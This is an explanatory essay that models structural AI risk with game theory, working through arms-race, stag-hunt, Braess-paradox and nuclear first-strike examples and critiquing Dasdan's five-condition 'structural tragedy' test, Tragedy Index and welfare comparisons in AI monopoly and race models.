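# Structural AI risk as a game-theoretic claim: how to model and test bad equilibria among non-malicious actors

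## What structural AI risk is, and the game theory used to describe it

Structural AI risk is risk that AI creates or increases by changing the incentives and environment in which people make decisions. Harm can result even if nobody intends it and every AI system works as designed. A common example is nuclear deterrence, which holds while each state is confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI made missiles and submarines much easier to track, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and war could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in it.

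Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, is one way to make such a claim exact. In its terms, the claim is that AI moves rational actors into a stable outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Whether this is true in a given case depends on who the actors are, what they can do and what they want, so a model has to specify all three.

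### Where the idea comes from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article on the national-security site Lawfare. At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically. The clearest cases were malicious, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election. An accident meant an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing.

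Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the labels "misuse" and "accident" both draw attention to the last step before the harm, where a person misuses the technology or a system fails. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions and punishment of those at fault. Often the causal chain is much longer. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, and so helped to start and widen a war that grew largely out of defensive moves and uncertainty. This didn't require anyone to misuse the trains, which ran as their builders intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

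The article draws two questions from this. One is how AI affects structure, meaning the political, social and economic setting in which people act, and whether it pressures even competent, well-meaning decision-makers to make costly or risky choices. The nuclear example is one such case. Another is the worry that AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks pre-emptively. A third is the worry that AI will favour big companies until markets become monopolies.

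The other question is how structure affects AI, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A race between AI developers involves both questions, because the promise of AI creates the prize and competition for it affects how carefully developers build.

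The article compares such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. The underlying test is how much the risk would change if a single agent behaved differently. On the misuse and accident perspectives, the chance of harm should fall considerably if a malicious person loses the motive or the means, or if a careless engineer takes more care. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations the chance of harm would stay about the same.

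Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume this without demonstrating it for any case, and their Uber example fits it awkwardly. If the engineers had left the brake enabled, that death might well not have happened, but the risk across an industry of firms under similar pressure might have stayed the same. The result of the test therefore depends on whether it is applied to a single event or to a population of actors, and anyone who applies it should say which they mean.

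The article gives modellers a list of things to ask about any technology, but it contains no formal model with defined players, payoffs and an equilibrium. Most of the items on the list can be translated into parts of a game. New trade-offs between private gain and public harm change the payoffs, greater uncertainty or misunderstanding changes the players' information, and capabilities that spread easily change which options each player has. The translation takes judgment, though, and two careful people can model the same story as different games.

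### A perspective or a category

In 2022 Sam Clarke, writing with Jess Whittlestone, tried to clear up confusion about the term in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. The post treats structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk, by examining how incentives make actors, including competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that end in harm. This perspective doesn't require a fixed list of "structural risks", and a risk with structural causes may also be an accident or a misuse. The Uber crash, for example, involved both structural causes and some incompetence. If a laboratory publishes a language model to gain reputation and someone else uses it for mass misinformation, the case involves both structural causes and malice.

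On this reading, one can look at every risk structurally, so the sensible question is how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how far changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. Asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense. Clarke and Whittlestone allow that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but they say its boundaries would be vague.

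Much of the literature sorts AI risks into categories. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reports a high-level typology that splits catastrophic AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses three classes: misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) and "systemic risks". It says that most real risks will combine several factors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has one entry for races between AI developers or states and another for "multi-agent risks", where incentives lead to conflict or collusion. Both entries cover some structural risk.

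A formal definition must specify whether structure is a perspective or a category, because the two require different proofs. If structure is a perspective, the modeller compares a situation with and without the incentives that AI brings, and reports how much worse it turns out with them. Malice and error may be present in both versions. If structure is a category, the definition needs a membership rule. A rule requiring good intentions and working systems would exclude the misinformation case and perhaps the Uber crash, which some would rather call negligence. A rule requiring only that AI raised the risk by changing incentives would include many more cases, and would let a single event count both as structural and as an accident.

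### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) defines a strategic game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over all the combinations of actions the players might choose. The players can be people, firms or governments. A strategy is a player's complete plan. In the simplest games, everyone chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, so a strategy is just a choice of action.

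A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, as that player judges it. In the basic theory, only the order of the numbers matters. Payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2, and neither set measures how much the player prefers the best outcome to the second best.

A player's best reply is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else, so that nobody gains by changing only their own action. In symbols, a combination a* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every action aᵢ open to that player,

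uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and a*₋ᵢ stands for the equilibrium actions of all the others.

This Nash condition differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. It concerns whether a player would gain by acting differently, while their test concerns whether the danger would shrink. If a hundred farmers overgraze a common, a farmer who holds back loses income and the common is ruined anyway, so the situation meets both conditions. If there are only two farmers, the one who holds back may still lose income but spares half the grass. Overgrazing can then be an equilibrium even though one farmer's change would have made a large difference.

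Judging an equilibrium also requires a way to compare outcomes. One outcome is Pareto-better than another if at least one player prefers it and no player prefers the other. An equilibrium is Pareto-inferior if some feasible outcome is Pareto-better than it. This comparison is hard to dispute because it doesn't require weighing one player's gain against another's loss, but it leaves out anyone affected by the outcome who isn't a player.

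### Three games that can look alike

An arms race, one of Osborne's examples, illustrates all three games here. Countries A and B each decide whether to arm or refrain. Each table cell lists A's payoff first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 2 by refraining and 3 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by arming. Arming is A's best reply either way, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B, and both arm and get 1 each.

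None of the other cells is stable. If both countries refrain, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by arming. If only one has armed, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by arming too. Mutual arming is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is Pareto-inferior because both countries would be better off if both refrained.

The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual labels for the payoffs: T for the temptation of defecting alone (3 in the table), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0). Any two-player game in which both players rank the payoffs T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

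**Stag hunt**

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the two highest payoffs are swapped. Weapons are costly enough that each country would rather have none, provided the other has none either. If B refrains, A now gets 3 by refraining and only 2 by arming. If B arms, A still does better to arm, getting 1 instead of 0. Each country's best reply is to do what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, though both countries prefer mutual restraint. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to go after a hare alone.

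Which equilibrium the countries reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the numbers also measure how strongly each country prefers one outcome to another, and B will refrain with probability p, then A's expected payoff is 3p from refraining and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from arming. These are equal at p = ½, so A should refrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to refrain.

**Deadlock**

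| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game swaps the two middle payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because each country wants the weapons for reasons that have little to do with the other. By arming, A gets 3 instead of 1 if B refrains, and 2 instead of 0 if B arms. Arming dominates again, and mutual arming is again the only equilibrium, but now both countries prefer it to mutual restraint. No other outcome is Pareto-better either, since a country that arms alone gains at the other's expense, so the two countries face no dilemma.

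An observer who saw both countries arm could not tell from that alone which game they were in, yet the best response depends heavily on the game. In the stag hunt, credible assurance might be enough to bring both countries to restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma it would not be, because each country would do better to arm even if it were certain the other would not. Restraint would require changing the payoffs or making an agreement binding. In deadlock, a treaty requiring restraint would leave both countries worse off by their own preferences, whatever its effect on others.

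Deciding which game describes a real risk usually takes judgement. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and match them to six standard games. The model judged that 604 entries (37.5 per cent) involved genuine strategic interaction between several actors, and it matched each of these to about three games on average. The instructions allowed several matches per entry, so the average partly reflects the method. Deadlock was not one of the six games, so the exercise could not show how many apparent dilemmas are really deadlocks.

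### What "rational" and "equilibrium" leave open

A player can be rational without being selfish. In *A course in game theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) describe rational decision-makers as those who pursue well-defined objectives, and the theory does not prescribe those objectives. The economist Herbert Gintis (2005) makes the same point about what he calls the thin concept of rationality, which requires consistent preferences that can include concern for other people's welfare.

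Enough goodwill changes the game. Osborne sets an exercise on this. Suppose the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma above are material gains, and each player values their own gain plus a fraction α of the other's. Then R becomes 2 + 2α, T stays at 3, P becomes 1 + α and S becomes 3α. Defecting is the best reply to a cooperator only if 3 > 2 + 2α, and the best reply to a defector only if 1 + α > 3α. Both conditions simplify to α < ½, and above that threshold both players cooperate. Players who care about each other 40 per cent as much as about themselves are still in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3, R = 2.8, P = 1.4 and S = 1.2.

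Altruism towards the world at large may not prevent a dilemma. Two developers could each care only about humanity's future, yet each believe that humanity is safer if their own laboratory develops advanced AI first. They would then rank the outcomes differently, which is enough for a dilemma to arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when members of a group each rationally pursue their goals, whatever those goals are, they may achieve less of them than if they had not.

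An equilibrium is stable because no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Cobben and colleagues keep the Nash equilibrium separate from their measures of social welfare, and in the prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium does not maximize welfare. Calling mutual arming the equilibrium of that game explains why two countries might get stuck there, but it doesn't give them or a regulator a reason to want it.

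Whether an equilibrium is a good forecast depends on the game. The theory assumes that every player has correct beliefs about what the others will do, and Osborne justifies this by supposing that players have long experience against many different opponents. Firms competing to build a new technology may lack that experience, because the contest may happen only once, among a few firms that watch each other closely. This matters less in a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to anything the other player does, and players need to know only their own payoffs to see this. It matters far more in a stag hunt, where the same two countries with the same payoffs may end up armed or disarmed, depending entirely on what each expects the other to do.

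## Stating the claim: what must be shown

To say that AI leads rational actors into a bad equilibrium is to compare that equilibrium with something, and authors often leave the comparison vague. They may mean that the actors could do better now, or that the actors did better before AI. Writing the game as G(t) helps to keep these apart. Here t measures one AI capability, such as how reliably AI can locate hidden missiles. As t rises the players stay the same, while their options, payoffs and information may change. If t₀ is the level without the capability and t₁ the level with it, an author could be making any of three claims:

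- (a) In G(t₁), the players reach an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another outcome available in G(t₁).
- (b) The equilibrium they reach in G(t₁) is worse for all of them than the one they reached in G(t₀).
- (c) Both games have the same equilibria, one good and one bad, but the players are more likely to reach the bad one in G(t₁).

In symbols, let a*(t) be the equilibrium the players reach in G(t). Claim (a) requires some outcome b, available in G(t₁), such that

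uᵢ(b; t₁) > uᵢ(a*(t₁); t₁) for every player i

and claim (b) requires that

uᵢ(a*(t₁); t₁) < uᵢ(a*(t₀); t₀) for every player i.

Claim (c) requires the bad equilibrium to be more probable at t₁ than at t₀, so it needs some account of how players reach one equilibrium or the other.

Claim (a) doesn't by itself involve AI. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma over battleships would have satisfied it a century ago. Anyone who blames AI for an equilibrium also has to compare it with t₀, which should stand for a world that lacks the capability but is otherwise the same. That world may differ from the world of ten years ago. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for instance, describe a threat to nuclear deterrence from AI combined with other emerging technologies. If better satellites would have exposed the missiles anyway, a before-and-after comparison would attribute too much of the danger to AI.

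### A new road that slows every driver

Claim (b) requires that a useful new option could leave everyone worse off. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that this can happen on roads, in a paper translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005).

In a common illustration, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through town A or through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The road from A to End is wide and takes 45 minutes whatever the traffic. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody gains by switching.

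The council then opens a link between A and B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to take the narrow road to A, cross the link and take the other narrow road to End needs just over 40 minutes, and others follow. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, and a wide one takes 45. Taking both narrow roads is therefore each driver's best reply, whatever the others do. All of them do so, and each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes.

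Claim (b) holds here, since every driver took 65 minutes before and takes 80 now. Claim (a) also holds, because the old roads are still there and the drivers could return to 65 minutes if they all ignored the link. A web note, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, calls the result counterintuitive rather than a real paradox, and explains it by the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum. A person deciding alone can always ignore an unhelpful option, but in a game, other people's use of that option changes the value of the old ones. Here it doubles the time on each narrow road.

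With slightly different numbers, claim (a) can be true while claim (b) is false. Suppose the council also widens the narrow roads a little, so that they take n/125 minutes. Everyone still uses the link, and each journey now takes 32 + 32 = 64 minutes. That is a minute less than before the roadworks, so claim (b) is false. But if nobody used the link, the even split would take 16 + 45 = 61 minutes, so claim (a) is still true. An AI capability could likewise improve everyone's position while competition wastes part of the gain, so showing the waste wouldn't show that anyone was worse off than before.

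### Missiles that AI can find

The nuclear example shows how claim (c) can turn into claim (b) as a capability improves. Two states in a crisis each decide whether to wait or strike, without seeing the other's choice:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, f |
| **A strikes** | f, 0 | 1, 1 |

The number f is a state's payoff from striking a rival that waits. It rises as AI tracking lets the striker find and destroy more of the rival's missiles. The values below are illustrative, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

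The reasoning behind the table is much older than the AI debate. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) analysed how the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe, so that even states content with the status quo may arm or attack. On this account, weapons that an enemy can easily destroy in their bases are especially dangerous, because their owner has to use them before losing them. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. AI tracking would have the opposite effect, making missiles more vulnerable.

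Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability p. Waiting gives A an expected payoff of 4p, and striking gives fp + (1 − p). Waiting is at least as good when

4p ≥ fp + 1 − p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/(5 − f)

as long as f is below 5. The right-hand side is the least confidence in B that A needs in order to wait.

| f | Confidence needed to wait | Equilibria | Safer bet under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
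| 2 | 1/3 | both wait; both strike | waiting |
| 3 | 1/2 | both wait; both strike | neither |
| 3.5 | 2/3 | both wait; both strike | striking |
| 5 | no confidence is enough | both strike | striking |

Raising f from 2 to 3.5 changes neither the two pure-strategy equilibria nor their payoffs. (It does change a third equilibrium, in which each state waits with probability 1/(5 − f).) The only payoff that changes is the one from attacking a waiting rival, which neither state receives in either pure-strategy equilibrium. However, a state that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to wait will itself wait at f = 2 and strike at f = 3.5. An analyst who compared only the payoffs at the two pure-strategy equilibria would miss this effect of AI.

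Game theorists describe this change using risk dominance, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a rival who is equally likely to take either action. It is also the equilibrium that a state loses more by leaving unilaterally. A state loses 4 − f by leaving mutual waiting and 1 by leaving mutual striking. At f = 2, these losses are 2 and 1, so mutual waiting is risk dominant. At f = 3.5, they are 0.5 and 1, so mutual striking is risk dominant. The switch occurs at f = 3, where the losses are equal.

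Claim (c), however, is about probabilities, and risk dominance doesn't give those without an assumption about what the states expect. Suppose each state's confidence in the other is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At f = 2 each state then waits two times in three, and both strike in one crisis out of nine. At f = 3.5 each waits one time in three, and both strike in four crises out of nine. If both states were instead 90 per cent confident in each other, they would wait in both cases, and tracking would make no difference until f reached about 3.9. Raising f from 2 to 3.5 therefore quadruples the chance of mutual attack under the first assumption but leaves it at zero under the second.

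When states need more confidence in each other to cooperate, the confidence they have may also fall. Jervis describes hunters who, by voicing doubts about one another, make everyone's defection more likely and more rational. Similarly, each state can work out that its rival now needs more reassurance, which is a reason to trust the rival less.

Once f exceeds 4, striking is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to wait, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At f = 5, a state gets 5 instead of 4 by striking a waiting rival, and 1 instead of 0 by striking a rival that also strikes. Mutual striking is the only equilibrium, and both states would prefer mutual waiting, so claim (a) holds. Claim (b) holds only if the states were waiting before AI, which the long absence of nuclear war suggests they were. If they had already been striking each other, AI would have removed the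 possibility of a stable peace without changing what happened.

Claim (b) can also hold without claim (a). Suppose f stays at 2, but tracking makes both states keep their forces on costly alert, which lowers each state's payoff from mutual waiting from 4 to 3. Both still wait, and no available outcome is better for both, but they are worse off than before. An agreement to wait would change nothing because they are already waiting. An agreement not to deploy the tracking system might help, but then the model should include deployment as a choice. The old situation is an available outcome in that larger game, so the claim that both states are worse off than before becomes an instance of claim (a).

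### Which payoffs AI changes

The example changes only f, and real tracking technology would probably change other payoffs too. With the usual labels for the payoffs (R for mutual waiting, T for striking a waiting rival, P for mutual striking and S for waiting while the rival strikes), the confidence a state needs in order to wait is

p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

provided that R > T and P > S. Jervis lists the changes in payoffs that make cooperation more likely, and each of them lowers p*: larger gains from mutual cooperation (R), smaller gains from exploiting the other side (T), higher costs of mutual defection (a lower P) and lower costs of being exploited (a higher S). Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. If AI tracking also made a first strike more damaging to its victim, so that S fell from 0 to −1 while f stayed at 2, the confidence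 needed would rise from one third to one half.

A sceptic could object to the assumption that P is higher than S. Jervis argues that when each side can retaliate after absorbing an attack, neither has any incentive to strike first in a crisis. In the table, a state that expects an attack would then gain nothing by striking as well, so P would be no higher than S and waiting would require no confidence that the other side will wait. The starting figure of one third therefore assumes that the forces are somewhat vulnerable. Someone who thinks submarines will stay hidden can reject the example without disputing the algebra.

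For a related reason, it matters which capability t measures. On Jervis's account, missiles create no pressure for early use if they are easy to destroy only after launch. AI that finds missiles in their bases and AI that helps to shoot them down in flight would therefore need separate models.

A modeller can also miss claim (a) by leaving out the better outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the case in which neither built, though it acknowledged that if both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off.

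### Whether one actor could reduce the danger

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test requires the danger to stay about the same when one agent behaves differently. An equilibrium can fail this test. For example, two farmers who overgraze a common can be in equilibrium even though either could spare half the grass by grazing less.

A situation can also pass the test without being an equilibrium, so neither condition implies the other. On the morning the link opens, the drivers are still split evenly between the old routes. If one of them switches to the link, nobody else's journey lengthens by more than a hundredth of a minute, so congestion stays about the same. But the driver who switches saves almost 25 minutes, so the even split is not an equilibrium.

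The result of the test can depend on how the modeller measures harm. Take mutual striking at f = 5, and suppose each state's attack kills ten million people. One state's restraint would halve the number of deaths, so the situation fails the test if harm is measured in deaths. It passes if harm is measured as the chance that some nuclear attack occurs, because the other state would still attack.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't specify whether the other actors may respond to the change, which also matters. At f = 3.5, if A visibly committed to waiting, B would do better to wait too, getting 4 instead of 3.5, and the danger would disappear. At f = 5, B would still strike. An author who argues that restraining a single state or company would achieve nothing therefore has to show how much harm that actor's restraint would prevent and how the others would react to it, in addition to showing an equilibrium.

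### Dasdan's five conditions

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, offers a general test for claims of this kind. A situation is a "structural tragedy", in Dasdan's terms, if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Several independent actors each control their own choices.
2. Each chooses between cooperating and defecting, and defection harms the others.
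3. Defecting pays each actor more than cooperating, whatever the others do (dominance).
4. Every actor prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.
5. Structural barriers, such as the lack of a central authority or of any way to verify compliance, prevent enforcement.

Dasdan's theorem assumes the first two conditions. It states that the other three are necessary and sufficient for universal defection to be the only Nash equilibrium, to be stable, to be worse for everyone than universal cooperation, and to persist unless there is radical change. Dasdan concludes that both long working hours and AI governance are structural tragedies.

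The "if" half is sound but adds little. When defecting is everyone's best reply to whatever the others do, universal defection is obviously the only equilibrium. The claim that this outcome is worse for everyone restates the fourth condition, and the claim that it persists largely restates the fifth.

The "only if" half is false, as the missile game shows. Suppose only A has AI tracking, so that f is 5 for A and 2 for B. Striking is A's best choice whatever B does. B would rather wait if A waited, so defection isn't dominant for B and the third condition fails. But B knows that A will strike, so B's best choice is to strike too. Mutual striking is the only equilibrium, each state gets 1 when both could have had 4, and the enforcement barriers can be arbitrarily severe. Every part of the theorem's conclusion therefore holds without the third condition. Dasdan observes that there might be several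 equilibria without dominance, but this doesn't establish that there must be.

This case could easily arise in practice, since one state may well acquire a capability before its rival. It also counts against Dasdan's statement that removing any one condition resolves the failure. Here B already prefers to wait if A waits, but the failure remains because A prefers to strike.

Requiring dominance also excludes every stag hunt. At f = 3.5 each state would wait if it were confident enough that the other would too, so the game is not a structural tragedy by Dasdan's definition, even if AI has just made war much more likely. Claim (c) can never qualify, because it requires a good equilibrium, which dominance rules out.

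Dasdan nevertheless marks bank runs and security dilemmas as meeting all five conditions. In the description of a bank run, depositors benefit from withdrawing "if others might withdraw", so the benefit is conditional. A depositor who is sure everyone else will leave their money in has no reason to withdraw. On security dilemmas, Jervis begins with the stag hunt and analyses it alongside the prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan seems to treat a strong fear of what others will do as dominance, but the two call for different remedies.

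The paper presents its table of ten cases, each with five ticks, as validation of the framework. Dasdan assigned the ticks, mostly from a few sentences per case, and eight of the ten cases were already familiar examples of coordination failure. The main contrasting case is deposit insurance, which Dasdan says stopped runs on insured deposits by removing dominance. A stag hunt explains this at least as well, because an insured depositor no longer needs to care what other depositors do.

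### The Tragedy Index

Dasdan also proposes a Tragedy Index to compare how hard different problems are to solve. Each condition scores 0 if absent, 10 if low, 100 if medium, 1,000 if high and 10,000 if extreme, and the index is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. For transformative AI, Dasdan rates the first two conditions high and the other three extreme, which gives 3,981. Climate change, bank runs and nuclear security dilemmas each score 1,000, while hockey players going without helmets for a slight advantage scores 16.

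The scores are Dasdan's own judgements, and the formula adds little to them. If low counts as 1 and extreme as 4, the index is 10 raised to the power of the average rating, and that average is 3.6 for AI and 3.0 for climate change. A scorer who rated AI's three extreme conditions as high would get 1,000 for AI, the same as for climate change. For today's competition over AI capabilities, as opposed to transformative breakthroughs, Dasdan suggests four high ratings, one extreme rating and an index of roughly 1,000, but the formula gives about 1,585 for those ratings.

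Dasdan writes that AI governance faces "orders-of-magnitude greater" difficulty than other severe tragedies, but AI's index score is 3,981, less than four times climate change's 1,000. Even that ratio depends on making each rating worth ten times the one below. If each were worth twice the one below, AI would score only about one and a half times as high as climate change. Dasdan concedes that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary and calls the index a heuristic for ranking problems. The ranking doesn't depend on that choice, but it could change if someone else assigned the ratings.

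Measures based on a game's payoffs avoid this dependence on labels, although someone still has to estimate the payoffs. Dasdan lists several, including the ratio R/P, which is 4 in the missile game. Adding 10 to every payoff would reduce that ratio to about 1.3 without changing any decision, so the ratio is meaningful only when the payoffs have a meaningful zero, as minutes of travel do. The same addition leaves the ratio (T − R)/(R − P) unchanged. In the missile game with f = 5, this second ratio is one third. Dasdan treats any value below 1 as a sign that coordination is feasible, but striking is still dominant in that game.

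### A checklist for judging a claimed case

1. Which AI capability does the claim concern, and what would the situation be without it if everything else stayed the same?
2. Who are the players, what can each of them do, and how does each rank the outcomes, including the one in which everybody holds back?
3. Would any player gain by changing only its own action? If so, the bad outcome isn't an equilibrium.
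4. If the claim is that the players could all do better, which available outcome do they all prefer?
5. If the claim is that AI made them all worse off, which equilibrium were they in without it, and what is the evidence?
6. If the claim is that AI made a bad equilibrium likelier, what do the players expect of each other, and does the change in payoffs move them past the point where they would act differently?
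7. Does the author conclude that no single actor can reduce the harm? That needs its own argument, including how the others would respond.
8. If a score or index supports the conclusion, who assigned the scores, and would the conclusion survive moving one or two of them by a single step?

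## Choosing the players and whose welfare counts

Claims (a) and (b) concern outcomes that are worse for every player, so they depend on who is in the model. Besides monopoly, Zwetsloot and Dafoe list two economic harms. AI could displace workers if it makes machines a better substitute for labour, and erode privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell. The monopolist's owners, the employers and the data sellers gain from these outcomes, so none of the three is Pareto-inferior to the situation before AI, though many people would call them all harmful.

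Zwetsloot and Dafoe end their article with the hope that rivals can find "mutual gains" in dealing with structural risks. This hope fits two states that both fear nuclear war, but dealing with a monopoly produces mutual gains only if somebody compensates the monopolist.

### A monopoly that AI creates

Suppose buyers want 10 − P units of a service when its price is P. Before AI, many firms supply it at a cost of 2 per unit, and competition keeps the price at 2. One firm's AI system then cuts its unit cost to zero. Its rivals close and can't easily return. The firm then raises the price to 5, the most profitable level. The table shows each group's gain in money. The buyers' gain is the most they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

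| | Price per unit | Buyers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition before AI | 2 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Monopoly with AI | 5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| AI service with a fixed fee of 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The monopoly costs buyers 19.5 and gives the owners 25, so claim (b) fails. Whether claim (a) holds depends on which arrangements are feasible. If buyers could jointly pay a fixed fee of 30 and then use the service freely, both groups would prefer that to the monopoly, so the monopoly would be Pareto-inferior. If the buyers are too scattered to negotiate and no regulator can act for them, that arrangement isn't feasible. A modeller can change whether claim (a) holds by allowing or ruling out this one form of compensation.

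Adding people to the comparison rarely helps show that an outcome is Pareto-inferior. An outcome is Pareto-inferior to another only if nobody prefers it, and each added person might. Two sellers who undercut each other may both wish they had kept prices high, but their customers prefer low prices, so low prices are no longer Pareto-inferior once the model counts the customers. Adding outsiders can make an outcome Pareto-inferior only if everyone already in the model is indifferent between it and the alternative.

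A modeller can also give outsiders choices, such as workers striking, customers leaving or voters demanding a law. This may change both the equilibrium and how we judge it, but it requires evidence that these groups have the power to act.

### Compensation tests and welfare functions

When a change helps some people and hurts others, economists often judge it by a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay. The AI monopoly passes because the owners could give buyers 19.5 and keep 5.5, although in the example they give buyers nothing.

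The test adds the value judgements that a dollar counts the same whoever receives it and that possible compensation is enough, even if nobody pays it. The first is especially a problem for privacy, because someone with little money can't offer much to keep their data private, however much they mind losing it.

A social welfare function can rank any two outcomes because it combines everyone's payoffs into a single score. Suppose a unit of gain to the owners counts w times as much as a unit to buyers. The monopoly then scores 12.5 + 25w, against 32 for competition, and is worse if w is below 0.78. Someone who sets w at 0.75 would call the monopoly harmful, while someone who sets it at 0.8 would call it an improvement. Such a function also needs payoffs that measure how much each person gains, on a scale that can be compared between people. The payoffs in a basic game only rank the outcomes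 for each player.

The modeler must also decide whose welfare the function includes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an economy in which AI agents use resources that humans would otherwise consume. On what the paper calls the successor view, this can count as a gain in welfare, and a planner maximizing total welfare might rationally let AI succeed humanity. The paper recommends augmenting human abilities to avoid reaching that point. The problem does not arise if the welfare function gives no weight to the agents' consumption.

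Papers on AI races often introduce a welfare function through a hypothetical "social planner". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, concludes that competitors racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) deploy it at a lower threshold than a planner would. This does not by itself show that every competitor would be better off waiting, and how to interpret it depends on whose losses the planner counts.

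### When each side cares about its lead

Under the Pareto comparison, a race also doesn't count as a bad equilibrium if the players care only about relative gains, meaning how far ahead of each other they are. If state A leads state B by 3 units of AI capability, A's payoff is 3 and B's is −3. The payoffs sum to zero in every outcome, so any change that helps one state hurts the other, and no outcome is Pareto-inferior.

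*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that states tend to put speed before control because of a "zero-sum mentality". Writers often use "zero-sum" loosely to mean intense rivalry. If the states' preferences were strictly zero-sum, they would have no common interest in slowing down. Anyone who thinks racing hurts both states must assume they also care about something besides the lead, such as survival.

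Catalini and colleagues model the race between two economies with the payoff

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

where mᵢ is an economy's own AI capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number for the strength of the rivalry (some race models use a similar weight called enmity). They describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so each side cuts it to the minimum. They argue that because ψ is positive, a side that pauses alone loses relative security.

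The formula doesn't guarantee a dilemma. If a side has capability 1 when it pauses for safety and 2 when it races, racing adds 1 to its own payoff whatever the rival does. A side's choice doesn't affect its rival's capability, so the gain would be the same even if ψ were zero, which means rivalry isn't the reason to race in this formula.

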